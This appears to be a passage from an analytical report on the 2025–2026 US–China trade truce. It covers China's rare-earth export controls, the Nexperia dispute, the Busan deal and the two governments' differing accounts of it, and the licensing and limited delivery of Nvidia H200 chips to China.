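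MOFCOM gave a different official justification, saying the controls were meant to keep rare earths out of weapons and meet China's non-proliferation obligations. But the same statement also complained about the Entity List and port fees, which were irrelevant to stopping military use and so raised doubt about the stated aim. The military reasons BIS gave for its May restrictions had raised the same doubt.

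Trump responded on 10 October by threatening a "massive" tariff increase and suggesting that he might cancel the meeting with Xi, according to Michigan Public's *Trump threatens 'massive' tariffs and cancelling meeting after China's rare earth curb* (2025). Later that day he announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "critical software", both to start on 1 November, according to NTD's *China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Aim to Damage Global Economy*. The tariff would have raised the additional US duties from 30 to 130 per cent, close to the April peak. The software controls could have been much broader than the restrictions on chip-design programs that BIS had lifted in July.

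MOFCOM replied that China did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one. Both governments soon softened their tone. American and Chinese officials held working-level talks on 13 October, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"*. Bessent said that Trump still expected to meet Xi.

On 15 October Greer said that neither the tariff nor the Chinese system was in force yet, and that he expected to return to "where we were a week ago". He was only partly right about China, because some of its controls had taken effect at once. A week earlier, the Affiliates Rule was already in force and the Chinese controls were not, so returning to that point would have cancelled China's measure and kept the American one. Beijing got better terms at the end of the month, when Bessent said the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule "in return for"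 a suspension of the October controls (Kharon, 2025).

### Nexperia

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia was caught between the two governments. It makes cheap, simple components such as diodes and transistors, and a modern car contains hundreds of them. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Nexperia was not listed, but the Affiliates Rule restricted it automatically because Wingtech owned all of it. BIS had issued a temporary licence for trade with such subsidiaries in allied countries, which gave Nexperia until late November to find a solution.

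On 30 September, a day after the rule took effect, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that allowed him to block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management without taking ownership of the company. He said the way Nexperia was run threatened to deprive Europe of important production and know-how. A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under outside management.

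Karremans denied that he had acted under American pressure, and he had concerns about Zhang's management that did not depend on the Affiliates Rule. But court documents show that US officials told the Dutch foreign ministry in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to qualify for an exemption from the planned rule. The rule therefore gave the Netherlands a strong reason to want Zhang replaced, whether or not Karremans acted because of it.

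China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary and its subcontractors from exporting certain components. Nexperia made many of its chips in Germany and Britain but sent about 70 per cent of its European output to China for packaging and testing, mostly to a plant in Dongguan. The European factories could still make silicon wafers, but carmakers could not get enough finished parts.

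Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in late October and cut output in the United States and Canada. Volkswagen warned that it might have to stop some production too. Other companies make similar components, but carmakers have to test a replacement before using it in a vehicle.

The dispute also split Nexperia. In late October its Dutch headquarters stopped supplying wafers to the Dongguan plant, saying local managers had not met its payment terms. China began to exempt some civilian exports in November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. By then the United States had also suspended the Affiliates Rule, but the Dongguan plant was still short of European wafers.

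## Kuala Lumpur and the Busan summit, October 2025

By mid-October 2025 Trump had threatened another 100 per cent tariff and new software controls from 1 November. Four of China's six new export control announcements were due to take effect on 8 November, and the tariff truce would expire on 10 November. American and Chinese negotiators worked out a deal in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Trump and Xi endorsed it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two governments published no joint text, so the best evidence of what they agreed is each government's account and the legal notices that followed.

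### The Kuala Lumpur framework

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang for the fifth round of talks since May, during a summit of Southeast Asian leaders. Bessent said afterwards that the 100 per cent tariff was no longer a threat, and that he expected China to delay its new rare-earth licensing system for a year while it reconsidered the policy, according to Reuters' *US, China talks sketch out rare earths, tariff pause* (2025).

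Li was more cautious, speaking of a "preliminary consensus" that each government still had to approve. China's official statement listed the subjects of the talks, including tariffs, port fees, farm trade and export controls, but gave no terms (Wang, Zhong and Xu, 2025, *China and US reach basic consensus*).

Asked on CBS on 26 October about limits on chip exports and on Chinese investment in the United States, Bessent also said, "There have been no changes in our export controls," according to Ma's *China will make ‘substantial’ purchases of U.S. soybeans* (2025). Four days later he confirmed that the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule, and MOFCOM listed that suspension among the results of the Kuala Lumpur talks. Bessent may have been answering only about chip controls, which the deal did not change. Or the Americans may have agreed to suspend the rule later that week, since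 he said the negotiators finished the Kuala Lumpur text only the night before the summit ended.

### The meeting in Busan

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour and 40 minutes. According to Bessent, Xi began by saying he thought they could agree on the consensus from Malaysia, which left the presidents free to discuss broader matters. The account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), is less final. It reports Xi as saying that the two teams had reached a consensus but should "work out and finalize the follow-up steps as soon as possible". It names artificial intelligence as a possible area of cooperation but doesn't mention chips or rare earths.

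Trump was much more definite on the flight home, telling reporters that "all of the rare earth has been settled" and rating the meeting 12 out of 10, according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025). He described the deal as a one-year agreement that the two countries would renegotiate every year, and expected them to extend it "very routinely". He planned to visit China in April, and Xi would visit the United States later.

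Neither Trump nor Greer mentioned the Affiliates Rule on the plane. Greer said the talks had focused on China's controls on rare earths. Bessent confirmed the American concession the same day, when an interviewer for Fox Business' *China Blinks* asked him about it directly. He expected the two governments to exchange signatures "possibly as soon as next week".

Kurtenbach (2025), in *Trump boasts after ‘amazing’ meeting with Xi*, noted that the first Chinese comments suggested the deal was not done. This was true at least for rare earths. Free Malaysia Today (2025), in *Bessent says US hopes to seal rare earths deal with China*, reported that in mid-November Bessent still hoped to finalise supply arrangements by Thanksgiving, at the end of the month, and warned that Washington had "lots of levers" if Beijing balked.

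### Two accounts of the terms

MOFCOM published its summary on 30 October, and the White House followed on 1 November with a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The table compares the two.

| Subject | White House | MOFCOM | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth controls of 9 October | China suspends them worldwide; no end date | China suspends them for one year and will "study and refine specific plans" | Partly: only MOFCOM gives a time limit |
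| General licences | China issues them for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which means the "de facto removal" of earlier controls | Not mentioned | No |
| Affiliates Rule | The US suspends it for one year | The US suspends it for one year | Yes |
| Investigations of US chip companies | China terminates them | Consensus on handling "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" | No: MOFCOM promises no closures |
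| Nexperia | China takes "appropriate measures" so that its Chinese plants can resume trade | Not named | No |
| US tariffs | 10 points off the fentanyl tariff; higher "reciprocal" rates suspended until 10 November 2026 | The same cut; 24 points suspended for another year | Yes |
| Chinese tariffs | China suspends all retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | "Corresponding adjustments" | Partly: MOFCOM gives no details |
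| Port fees | The US suspends its measures for one year; China removes its retaliation | Each side suspends its measures for one year | No: removal against suspension |
| Soybeans | At least 12 million tonnes in the last two months of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 | Consensus on expanding farm trade | No: MOFCOM gives no quantities |

The White House listed ten Chinese actions and four American ones, which fitted its claim of a "massive victory". China's Ministry of Commerce described three exchanges, each an American step followed by a Chinese one, which made the deal look equal and presented China's measures as responses.

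MOFCOM's omission of a commitment did not mean that China denied making it. Its summary was short, and the mention of individual companies could have covered Nexperia as well as Nvidia and Qualcomm. The summary also included points that the White House left out, including "positive commitments" by the United States on investment and a promise to resolve the dispute over TikTok, the Chinese-owned video platform. But companies and farmers who relied on the American account had no public Chinese promise to cite if the licences or orders failed to arrive.

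The tariff terms are clearer. Trump halved the 20 per cent tariff he had imposed over China's role in producing fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, and China was to stop shipping to North America certain chemicals used to make the drug. Including the 10 per cent "reciprocal" tariff, the additional US duties introduced in 2025 fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Trump's figures of 57 and 47 per cent also counted older tariffs.

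### The White House's changed wording

The biggest disagreement is about China's older mineral controls. The fact sheet now states that general licences mean "the de facto removal of controls China imposed since 2023", but early reports give different dates. Outlook Business' *China to End Rare Earths Export Controls, Probes on US Companies* quotes the same sentence as ending "controls China imposed in April 2025 and October 2022", and Fortune (2025) reported those two dates on 1 November.

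The White House did change the text. A copy of the White House page on a website of the accounting firm KPMG has the new wording, under a banner showing that the government shutdown had lasted 36 days and 7 hours. The shutdown began on 1 October, so the copy dates from 6 November, and the White House must have rewritten the sentence within five days. It kept the original date of 1 November and added no correction notice. Another copy has the new dates but mentions Chinese purchases of "hardwood logs", where the KPMG copy has "hardwood and softwood logs". The White House therefore seems to have edited the fact sheet at least twice.

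The original "October 2022" was probably a mistake, because that is when the United States restricted advanced chips. China's licensing rules for gallium, germanium and graphite date from 2023, so "since 2023" covers them and the rare-earth rules of April 2025.

The new dates don't make the claim about removal any more accurate. Even with general licences, the controls stay in force, and MOFCOM decides who gets a licence and for how long. If MOFCOM issued these licences freely, American factories might hardly notice the controls. But it could also let the licences expire during the next dispute without passing a new rule. In May 2026 the White House tacitly accepted that China's licensing system was staying, according to Aaj News' *White House gets small rare earth win*.

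### The notices that carried out the deal

The notices both governments published in November are more precise than their summaries.

| Measure | Notice | Suspended from | Suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Affiliates Rule | BIS rule published on 12 November | 10 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 |
| China's six announcements of 9 October | MOFCOM Announcement 70 | 7 November 2025 | 10 November 2026 |
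| China's near-ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard materials to the United States | MOFCOM Announcement 72 | 9 November 2025 | 27 November 2026 |
| China's unreliable entity listings of 4 April 2025 | MOFCOM notice of 5 November | 10 November 2025 | One year later |
| China's unreliable entity listings of 4 March 2025 | MOFCOM notice of 5 November | Ended on 10 November 2025 | No return date |
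| China's rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 | None | Not suspended | – |

MOFCOM's Announcement No. 70, issued on 7 November, suspended all six October announcements in a single sentence. Four of them were due to take effect the next day, and the rules on foreign-made rare-earth goods were due to start on 1 December, so in suspending these China gave up a threat rather than a working control. But its controls on rare-earth technology and on shipping Chinese-origin rare-earth goods between foreign countries had been in force since 9 October.

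China made a separate concession on gallium. In December 2024 it had announced that it would in principle stop allowing exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. MOFCOM suspended that clause until 27 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025). Exports to American buyers could again be licensed, as before December 2024, but Chinese exporters still had to apply. The suspension covered only the second clause of the 2024 notice, as Global Times' *MOFCOM suspends part of export control measures to US* (2025) pointed out. The first clause, a ban on dual-use exports to American military users, stayed in force.

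None of these notices suspended the April rare-earth rules, which had caused the shortages at car plants in May. A Chinese exporter of dysprosium magnets still needed a licence after Busan.

MOFCOM ended the retaliatory measures it had imposed on American companies under its unreliable entity notices of 4 March, but only suspended those of 4 April, according to Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*. The White House blurred that distinction when it wrote of "removal".

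### Automatic return and repeal

If BIS had repealed the Affiliates Rule, the old Entity List rules would have applied indefinitely. To bring the 50 per cent test back, BIS would have had to issue a new rule, which Beijing would almost certainly have treated as an escalation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scheduled the rule's return in the same notice that suspended it. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule's changes on 10 November 2025 and scheduled them to return on 10 November 2026, "extending indefinitely", unless BIS acts to keep the rule suspended.

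This gave the United States some leverage, because China would need another extension after a year and Washington could threaten to withhold it without drafting a new rule. MOFCOM's suspension gave China similar leverage, because it did not repeal the six announcements. Without further action, the American rule would have returned on 10 November 2026, most of the suspended Chinese controls about a day later, and the near-ban on gallium at the end of the month. In November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October controls to January 2027, according to Global Trade Alert's *Temporary suspension of additional export controls for rare earth-related technologies* (2025).

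The suspension gave exporters less relief than repeal would have, because a company that dismantled its ownership checks in November 2025 might have needed them again a year later. Only BIS could suspend the rule, so it stayed in force for eleven days after Bessent announced the suspension. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, advised clients to keep complying until the official notice appeared and to consider better ways of screening customers in case the rule returned.

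The suspension is harder to reconcile with the security case for the rule. In its November notice, BIS gave no reason for restoring a standard it had called inadequate in September, and did not mention China or rare earths. It promised only to "continue to evaluate" the security and foreign policy interests involved. ArentFox Schiff (2025) pointed out that the Treasury Secretary, not BIS, had announced the suspension. BIS also suspended the whole rule, so the rule no longer covered the subsidiaries of listed companies from Russia and other countries outside the deal, although other US restrictions still applied to many of them.

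Another weakness of a suspension with a published end date is that it gives buyers time to stockpile. BIS itself made this argument against delaying the 2022 chip restrictions. Under the Busan deal, the unlisted subsidiaries of blacklisted companies had twelve months to buy American goods, or to change their ownership so that the rule would not cover them when it returned.

### Why Blackwell stayed out

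Blackwell was Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips on the market in 2025, succeeding the generation that includes the H20 and H200. On 29 October, the day before the summit, Trump called the chip "super-duper" and said he might discuss it with Xi, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's Blackwell Chip Not Discussed at Busan Summit* (2025).

After the meeting, a reporter asked Trump whether he would allow exports of a downgraded Blackwell. "Not the Blackwell," he answered, but he said "a lot of the chips" were still open for discussion. Greer said that Blackwell "of course" had not come up. Trump said he had told Xi that chip purchases were between China and Nvidia, with the United States as a sort of referee. That understated Washington's role, because Nvidia could not ship a restricted chip to China without a licence from BIS. Beijing was also an obstacle. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks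 With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) noted that Beijing had been discouraging Chinese companies from using weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had already approved.

In a CBS interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump said the United States would keep the most advanced chips for itself. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterwards that senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Greer and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, had opposed letting China buy Blackwell chips and warned Trump of the national security risk. The report relied on unnamed sources, but it would explain why Trump dropped the subject within a day of raising it in public.

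The administration therefore refused to trade its most valuable chip, even though China had just threatened supplies that factories around the world needed. But no law or published policy prevented Trump from offering it. If the Journal was right, his advisers had to persuade him not to, and China had reason to ask again.

### Arguments for and against the deal

Bessent made the fullest case for the deal in his Fox Business interview. He argued that China's October controls threatened the whole world and that Trump had stopped them for everyone. He said exempting only the United States would have achieved little because American manufacturers share supply chains with Europe, Japan, South Korea and India. He warned that the controls could have shut down much of industry and caused a substantial fall in GDP, but did not explain how he reached that conclusion.

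The United States also gave up few long-standing measures. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks, and the limits on advanced chips and most of the tariffs stayed. Bessent told the Financial Times that the Chinese controls were a "mistake" because they had alerted other countries to the danger of depending on China, according to AFP's *China made a ‘mistake’ with rare-earth controls*. On this view, a year's pause helps the United States and its allies most, because it gives them time to build their own refineries and magnet plants.

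American farmers had a more immediate reason to welcome the deal, since China had bought no American soybeans in September. USTR's *U.S.-China Trade and Economic Deal Draws Praise* (2025), a collection of favourable comments, quotes Zippy Duvall, president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, as encouraged by the promised purchases. The 25 million tonnes a year would be a little under a quarter of the more than 105 million tonnes of soybeans China imported in 2024.

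Critics thought Trump had conceded too much. Bloomberg's *Trump Touts Rare-Earth Win in Talks Showing Xi’s Strong Hand* (2025) said he "had to give at least as much as he got". An expert interviewed for Good Morning America's *Trump touts short-term deal with China after Xi meeting* (2025) found it hard to see the deal as a major American win. China had stopped buying soybeans and then threatened rare-earth supplies. In return for agreeing to relent on both, it received lower tariffs and a pause in a US security rule. It also kept the April controls, so it could still restrict magnet exports whenever it chose.

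A year is also too short to end the dependence that made the threat effective. When the Fox Business interviewer asked whether the United States could become independent in magnets in that time, Bessent described the administration's efforts since January and called the problem "20 years in the making", but did not answer. The International Energy Agency projects a large shortfall in magnet production outside China even in 2035, which suggests that the United States could not.

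Much of the disagreement comes from using different starting points. Compared with late September, before the Affiliates Rule, the United States gave up no export controls and avoided a much wider Chinese one. Compared with mid-October, it suspended a rule that was fully in force in return for China suspending controls that mostly were not. The terms that both governments confirmed support neither a "massive victory" nor a rout, because each side mainly paused measures it had introduced that autumn. The American claim to have won more depended on general licences, closed investigations and soybean orders, which MOFCOM either left out or described vaguely.

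## The approval of H200 sales to China

The Busan deal did not change the American limits on advanced chips, but Trump eased one of them less than six weeks later, announcing on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, which Chinese officials had been discouraging companies from buying since the summer. The offer also covered AMD's comparable MI325X, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. Trump added a condition in a post quoted by ArcaMax: "$25% will be paid to the United States of America."

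### Was the H200 part of the truce?

Neither government mentioned the H200 in its summary of the Busan deal. MOFCOM's omission is the better evidence that H200 sales were not part of the deal. The White House had an obvious reason to leave out a concession on chips, but MOFCOM presented the deal as a series of American steps that China had matched, and allowing H200 sales would have been the most impressive of those steps. The omission is not conclusive, however, because China had refused in July to acknowledge the H20 as part of a bargain.

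Some evidence links the decision to the talks with China. On the flight home from Busan, Trump said that "a lot of the chips" were still open for discussion. In his December post, he wrote that he had told Xi about the decision and Xi had responded positively. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the arrangement as a licensing agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing. Democrats in Congress said the administration was using the H200 as a bargaining chip in trade talks, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*.

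The same Reuters report also offers another explanation, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for the sales for months. Trump's wording suggests that he told Xi about a decision rather than negotiated one. Lutnick had openly tied the H20 to magnets, but officials defended the H200 sales as good for American industry. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau press release that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The payment Trump demanded would also go to the US government and would not require Chinese concessions on minerals or market access.

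China later stopped its own companies from importing the H200. This is also evidence against a bargain, because a government that had given something up to get the chip would be unlikely to block it. Most likely, Huang's lobbying produced the decision and the truce made it easier to take. If so, the United States relaxed one of its main security controls without getting any known concession from China.

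### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision on 15 January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left the 2023 chip thresholds in place, so Nvidia still needs a licence for every H200 it exports to China. Officials previously reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. They now review an application case by case if the chip falls below two performance ceilings and the exporter supplies a long set of certifications. Without the certifications, the presumption of denial still applies.

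The first ceiling is on total processing performance and the second on memory bandwidth. The table compares the two chips BIS named with these ceilings, using the manufacturers' specifications.

| | Ceiling | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | Below 21,000 | 15,832 | About 20,900 |
| Memory bandwidth | Below 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 6,000 GB/s |

The H200 reaches about three quarters of each ceiling. The MI325X falls just under the first, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit chips that two American companies already sold. John Moolenaar had proposed tying them instead to what Chinese manufacturers could make.

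The easier policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Nvidia therefore cannot use it to sell a new chip designed for China to fall just under the ceilings, the approach it took with the H20.

The approval also covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a chip sent from there straight to China would still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia first has to bring the chips into the United States, where the government collects its 25 per cent as an import duty. Chinese companies' data centres in other countries also remain under a presumption of denial. BIS would therefore judge an H200 for a Tencent data centre in Shenzhen more leniently than one for a Tencent data centre in Singapore.

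#### Testing in the United States

Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must check that the chips perform as the exporter described. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the buyer or seller. It can test a sample from each batch.

BIS said in a press release quoted by Nextgov that the tests verify "performance and security". The measurements listed in the rule all concern performance, such as processing speed, memory and the speed of links to other chips. They would show if a company had shipped a stronger chip than it declared, but would not help BIS find out where the chip went afterwards.

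#### Checks on buyers

BIS relies on information the exporter provides about the customer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening its own customers, and list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places who would rent computing power on the chips.

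Cloud companies also need BIS's permission to transfer the weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) of any model trained on the chips to a user the licence application did not disclose. Alibaba and Tencent run cloud services, and several Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the rule would require American permission to publish a model trained on the chips through such a service.

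Most of the information BIS receives comes from the Chinese buyer through the exporter. BIS says it will check the certifications, but it has no easy way to inspect a data centre in China. Matt Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, told a House hearing in January that the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Representative Jim Costa, a Democrat, found the ban unconvincing because of China's military-civil fusion strategy.

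Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, was worried about the sales but pointed several times to the rule's conditions on military users and remote access. Bill Huizenga, also a Republican, said he appreciated the rule but added that rules are only as good as the willingness to enforce them. Gregory Meeks, the committee's top Democrat, doubted that the administration would "pick the right customers from the start".

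#### Protection of American supply

The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so if officials applied this condition strictly, exporters would struggle to show when supply is short that making more H200s had not displaced chips for American users.

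BIS also capped the total processing power of each product exported to China at half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers since the product went on sale. Because every H200 has the same processing power, if Nvidia had shipped one million of them to American customers, the cap would be 500,000 chips. If it had already sent 300,000 to China, it could apply to send 200,000 more.

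The cap is half of a chip's American sales, including sales from past years. This favors older chips such as the H200, which was among Nvidia's best products before American customers moved on to Blackwell. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its cap is zero.

BIS said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. This aim is much less ambitious than the one it gave for the chip controls in 2023, when it argued that models trained on advanced chips could help China design weapons. A Chinese laboratory could do such work with far less computing power than the United States has, and BIS did not argue in January that this danger had passed.

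### Licences for 879,868 chips

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish the figures for the H200 and MI325X. Companies asked to sell 3,444,160 of these chips to China and BIS approved 879,868, under 21 applications, according to a BIS summary dated 11 May 2026 and cited in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) gives rounded versions of both totals.

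BIS therefore approved about a quarter of the chips the companies requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) quotes Stacy Rasgon, a Bernstein analyst, who took this as a sign that officials were not approving everything "willy nilly". The ratio is a weak measure of strictness, though, because exporters can ask for more than they expect to get. Nvidia sought 445,000 H200s for Tencent alone in one application of 19 December 2025. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

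Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0 per cent |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5 per cent |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9 per cent |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9 per cent |

Chris McGuire, who also wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of China's chip deficit, said it was "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China, according to Reuters in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). His percentage matches the approvals, but the records list the approved licences as not yet shipped and do not show who received the chips.

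The Pentagon's list restricts the companies' business with the American military but does not by itself ban exports to them. BIS uses its own definition of a military user, so approving Tencent did not automatically break the January rule. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Even so, BIS cleared these companies to buy AI chips in the same year that the Pentagon named them as military companies, which is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the ban on military use.

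The records raise more serious doubts about some of the middlemen. Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast called suspected "smuggling fronts". The New York Times had found earlier in November that New Matrix, which had permission to assemble H200 servers, had an empty office in Beijing and ties to a blacklisted company called Wise Road, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). The Affiliates Rule would have automatically restricted New Matrix if Wise Road owned at least half of it, but BIS had suspended the rule under the Busan deal. An empty office doesn't prove smuggling, but it suggests that the checks on buyers were poor, especially as Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

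#### Pressure on licensing staff

On the same day as Mast's release, news spread of pressure inside BIS. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Kessler had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two of the three said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections.

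The Commerce Department defended its licensing when the House records came out. It said the January rule imposes "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants, and a BIS spokesperson said decisions involve consultation among several agencies. The spokesperson's statement doesn't contradict The Information's account, because an official can consult the Pentagon and then overrule it. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

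The slow process and the pressure could both be real. Staff may have spent months on the first applications before Kessler lost patience. But The Information's sources are anonymous, and the published records end in May, so they don't cover how officials handled the later applications.

#### What the chips could add to Chinese computing power

In a rough comparison, the approved chips far exceeded Huawei's annual output. Kessler estimated Huawei's 2025 output at about 200,000 advanced chips. If each was as good as an H200, which is probably generous to Huawei, and each MI325X counts as one H200, the approved chips would equal 4.4 years of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate. The 3.4 million that companies sought would equal 17 years. If Huawei tripled its output in 2026, the approved chips would still equal almost one and a half times that year's production.

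The result depends heavily on Kessler's figure, which may be too low, and it excludes other Chinese chipmakers. It also assumes that every approved chip arrives. On the other hand, it leaves out the H200's advantages in memory and software, which make the chips easier to use together.

A single batch of chips also loses value quickly. If the computing power used for leading training runs keeps growing at McGuire's rate of 4.2 times a year, a cluster big enough for such a run today could supply less than a quarter of the computing power needed a year later. Continuing sales would therefore help Chinese developers keep up far more than one large delivery would. Early delivery would also help them for the same reason, but almost none of the approved chips arrived early.

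### From licences to deliveries

Beijing began blocking the H200 before BIS had issued any licences under the new rule. The week BIS published the rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told agents the chips were not allowed into the country, and that the government had told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the chip, according to a headline in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

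By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but Reuters found that none had received any. On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that his statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

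In August, China relented slightly and began admitting H200s under its own import licences, granted case by case. ByteDance and Tencent were among the first recipients. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese buyers now needed permission from both governments, and Beijing was stricter than Washington.

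At the end of August, Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). But in the quarter that ended on 25 October, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China.

On 17 November, Colette Kress announced those sales and said on the same earnings call that Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. She had replaced Huang as interim chief executive the week before.

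### Reconciling the figures

The published numbers look inconsistent because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3,444,160 chips | H200s and MI325Xs that companies asked to export | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| 879,868 chips | H200s and MI325Xs that BIS approved | By 11 May 2026 |
| "Very few" | H200s and equivalents exported to the mainland and Hong Kong | By 14 July 2026 |
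| $2.4 billion | Nvidia's licensed sales to China | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| About 10,000 each | H200s that several large internet companies had obtained | By November 2026 |
| About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong, awaiting Chinese approval | November 2026 |

Nvidia has not published how many chips the $2.4 billion represents. It would be 96,000 chips at an assumed price of $25,000 each, 120,000 at $20,000, or 80,000 at $30,000. At any of these prices, Nvidia would have sold roughly a tenth of the number BIS had approved by May. This range fits Reuters' report of 10,000 chips per company if eight to twelve companies received that many. About ten companies had licences in May, and BIS approved at least three more by July.

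Even at $20,000 each, the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sold by late October. Nvidia or its partners may still have owned them, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated the number.

If the number is roughly right, it also affects what counts as a delivery. US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since 2020, so BIS considers a chip in a warehouse there already exported, even though it hasn't reached a developer in Beijing. The licence conditions still apply, but BIS has lost most of its practical control over the chip. China could admit the whole stock at short notice, a possibility that a count of chips running in mainland data centres would miss.

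The licensed sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, which is fair from an investor's point of view. The small share is less reassuring for security, because 10,000 good chips can matter a great deal to a Chinese developer that has few other ways to get them.

### Why Beijing held back

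Reuters attributes the restrictions to China's wish to depend less on American technology. The H200 is a greater threat to Huawei in its home market than the H20 was, because it is good at training models as well as running them.

Beijing also had reason to let some chips in, because Chinese AI companies face growing demand for computing power that domestic factories cannot meet. Import licences allowed the government to relieve the worst shortages while keeping most of the market for Chinese suppliers. Requiring companies to keep most of their chips outside the mainland served the same purpose, since they could use the computing power without filling mainland data centres with Nvidia hardware.

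The terms of the American rule may also have made the H200 less attractive. Chinese buyers had to tell BIS how they protected their buildings and who rented their computers, and an American laboratory would handle some of the chips before delivery. Months earlier, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about hidden functions in the H20. There is no direct evidence that the new conditions affected Beijing's decision, but they gave officials who were suspicious of the H20 more to object to.

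China may also have refused the H200 in the hope of a better offer. After it turned down the H20, Washington offered a much stronger chip, and Blackwell was the obvious next request. But industrial policy better explains the partial opening in August, because a government refusing the chip only to bargain would have had little reason to set up a licensing system and ration imports among its companies.

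The H200 sales tested Lutnick's argument about dependence with a much better chip than the H20. Although American officials could decide how many chips to offer, Beijing limited China's dependence by controlling how many were imported.

### Nvidia's withdrawal

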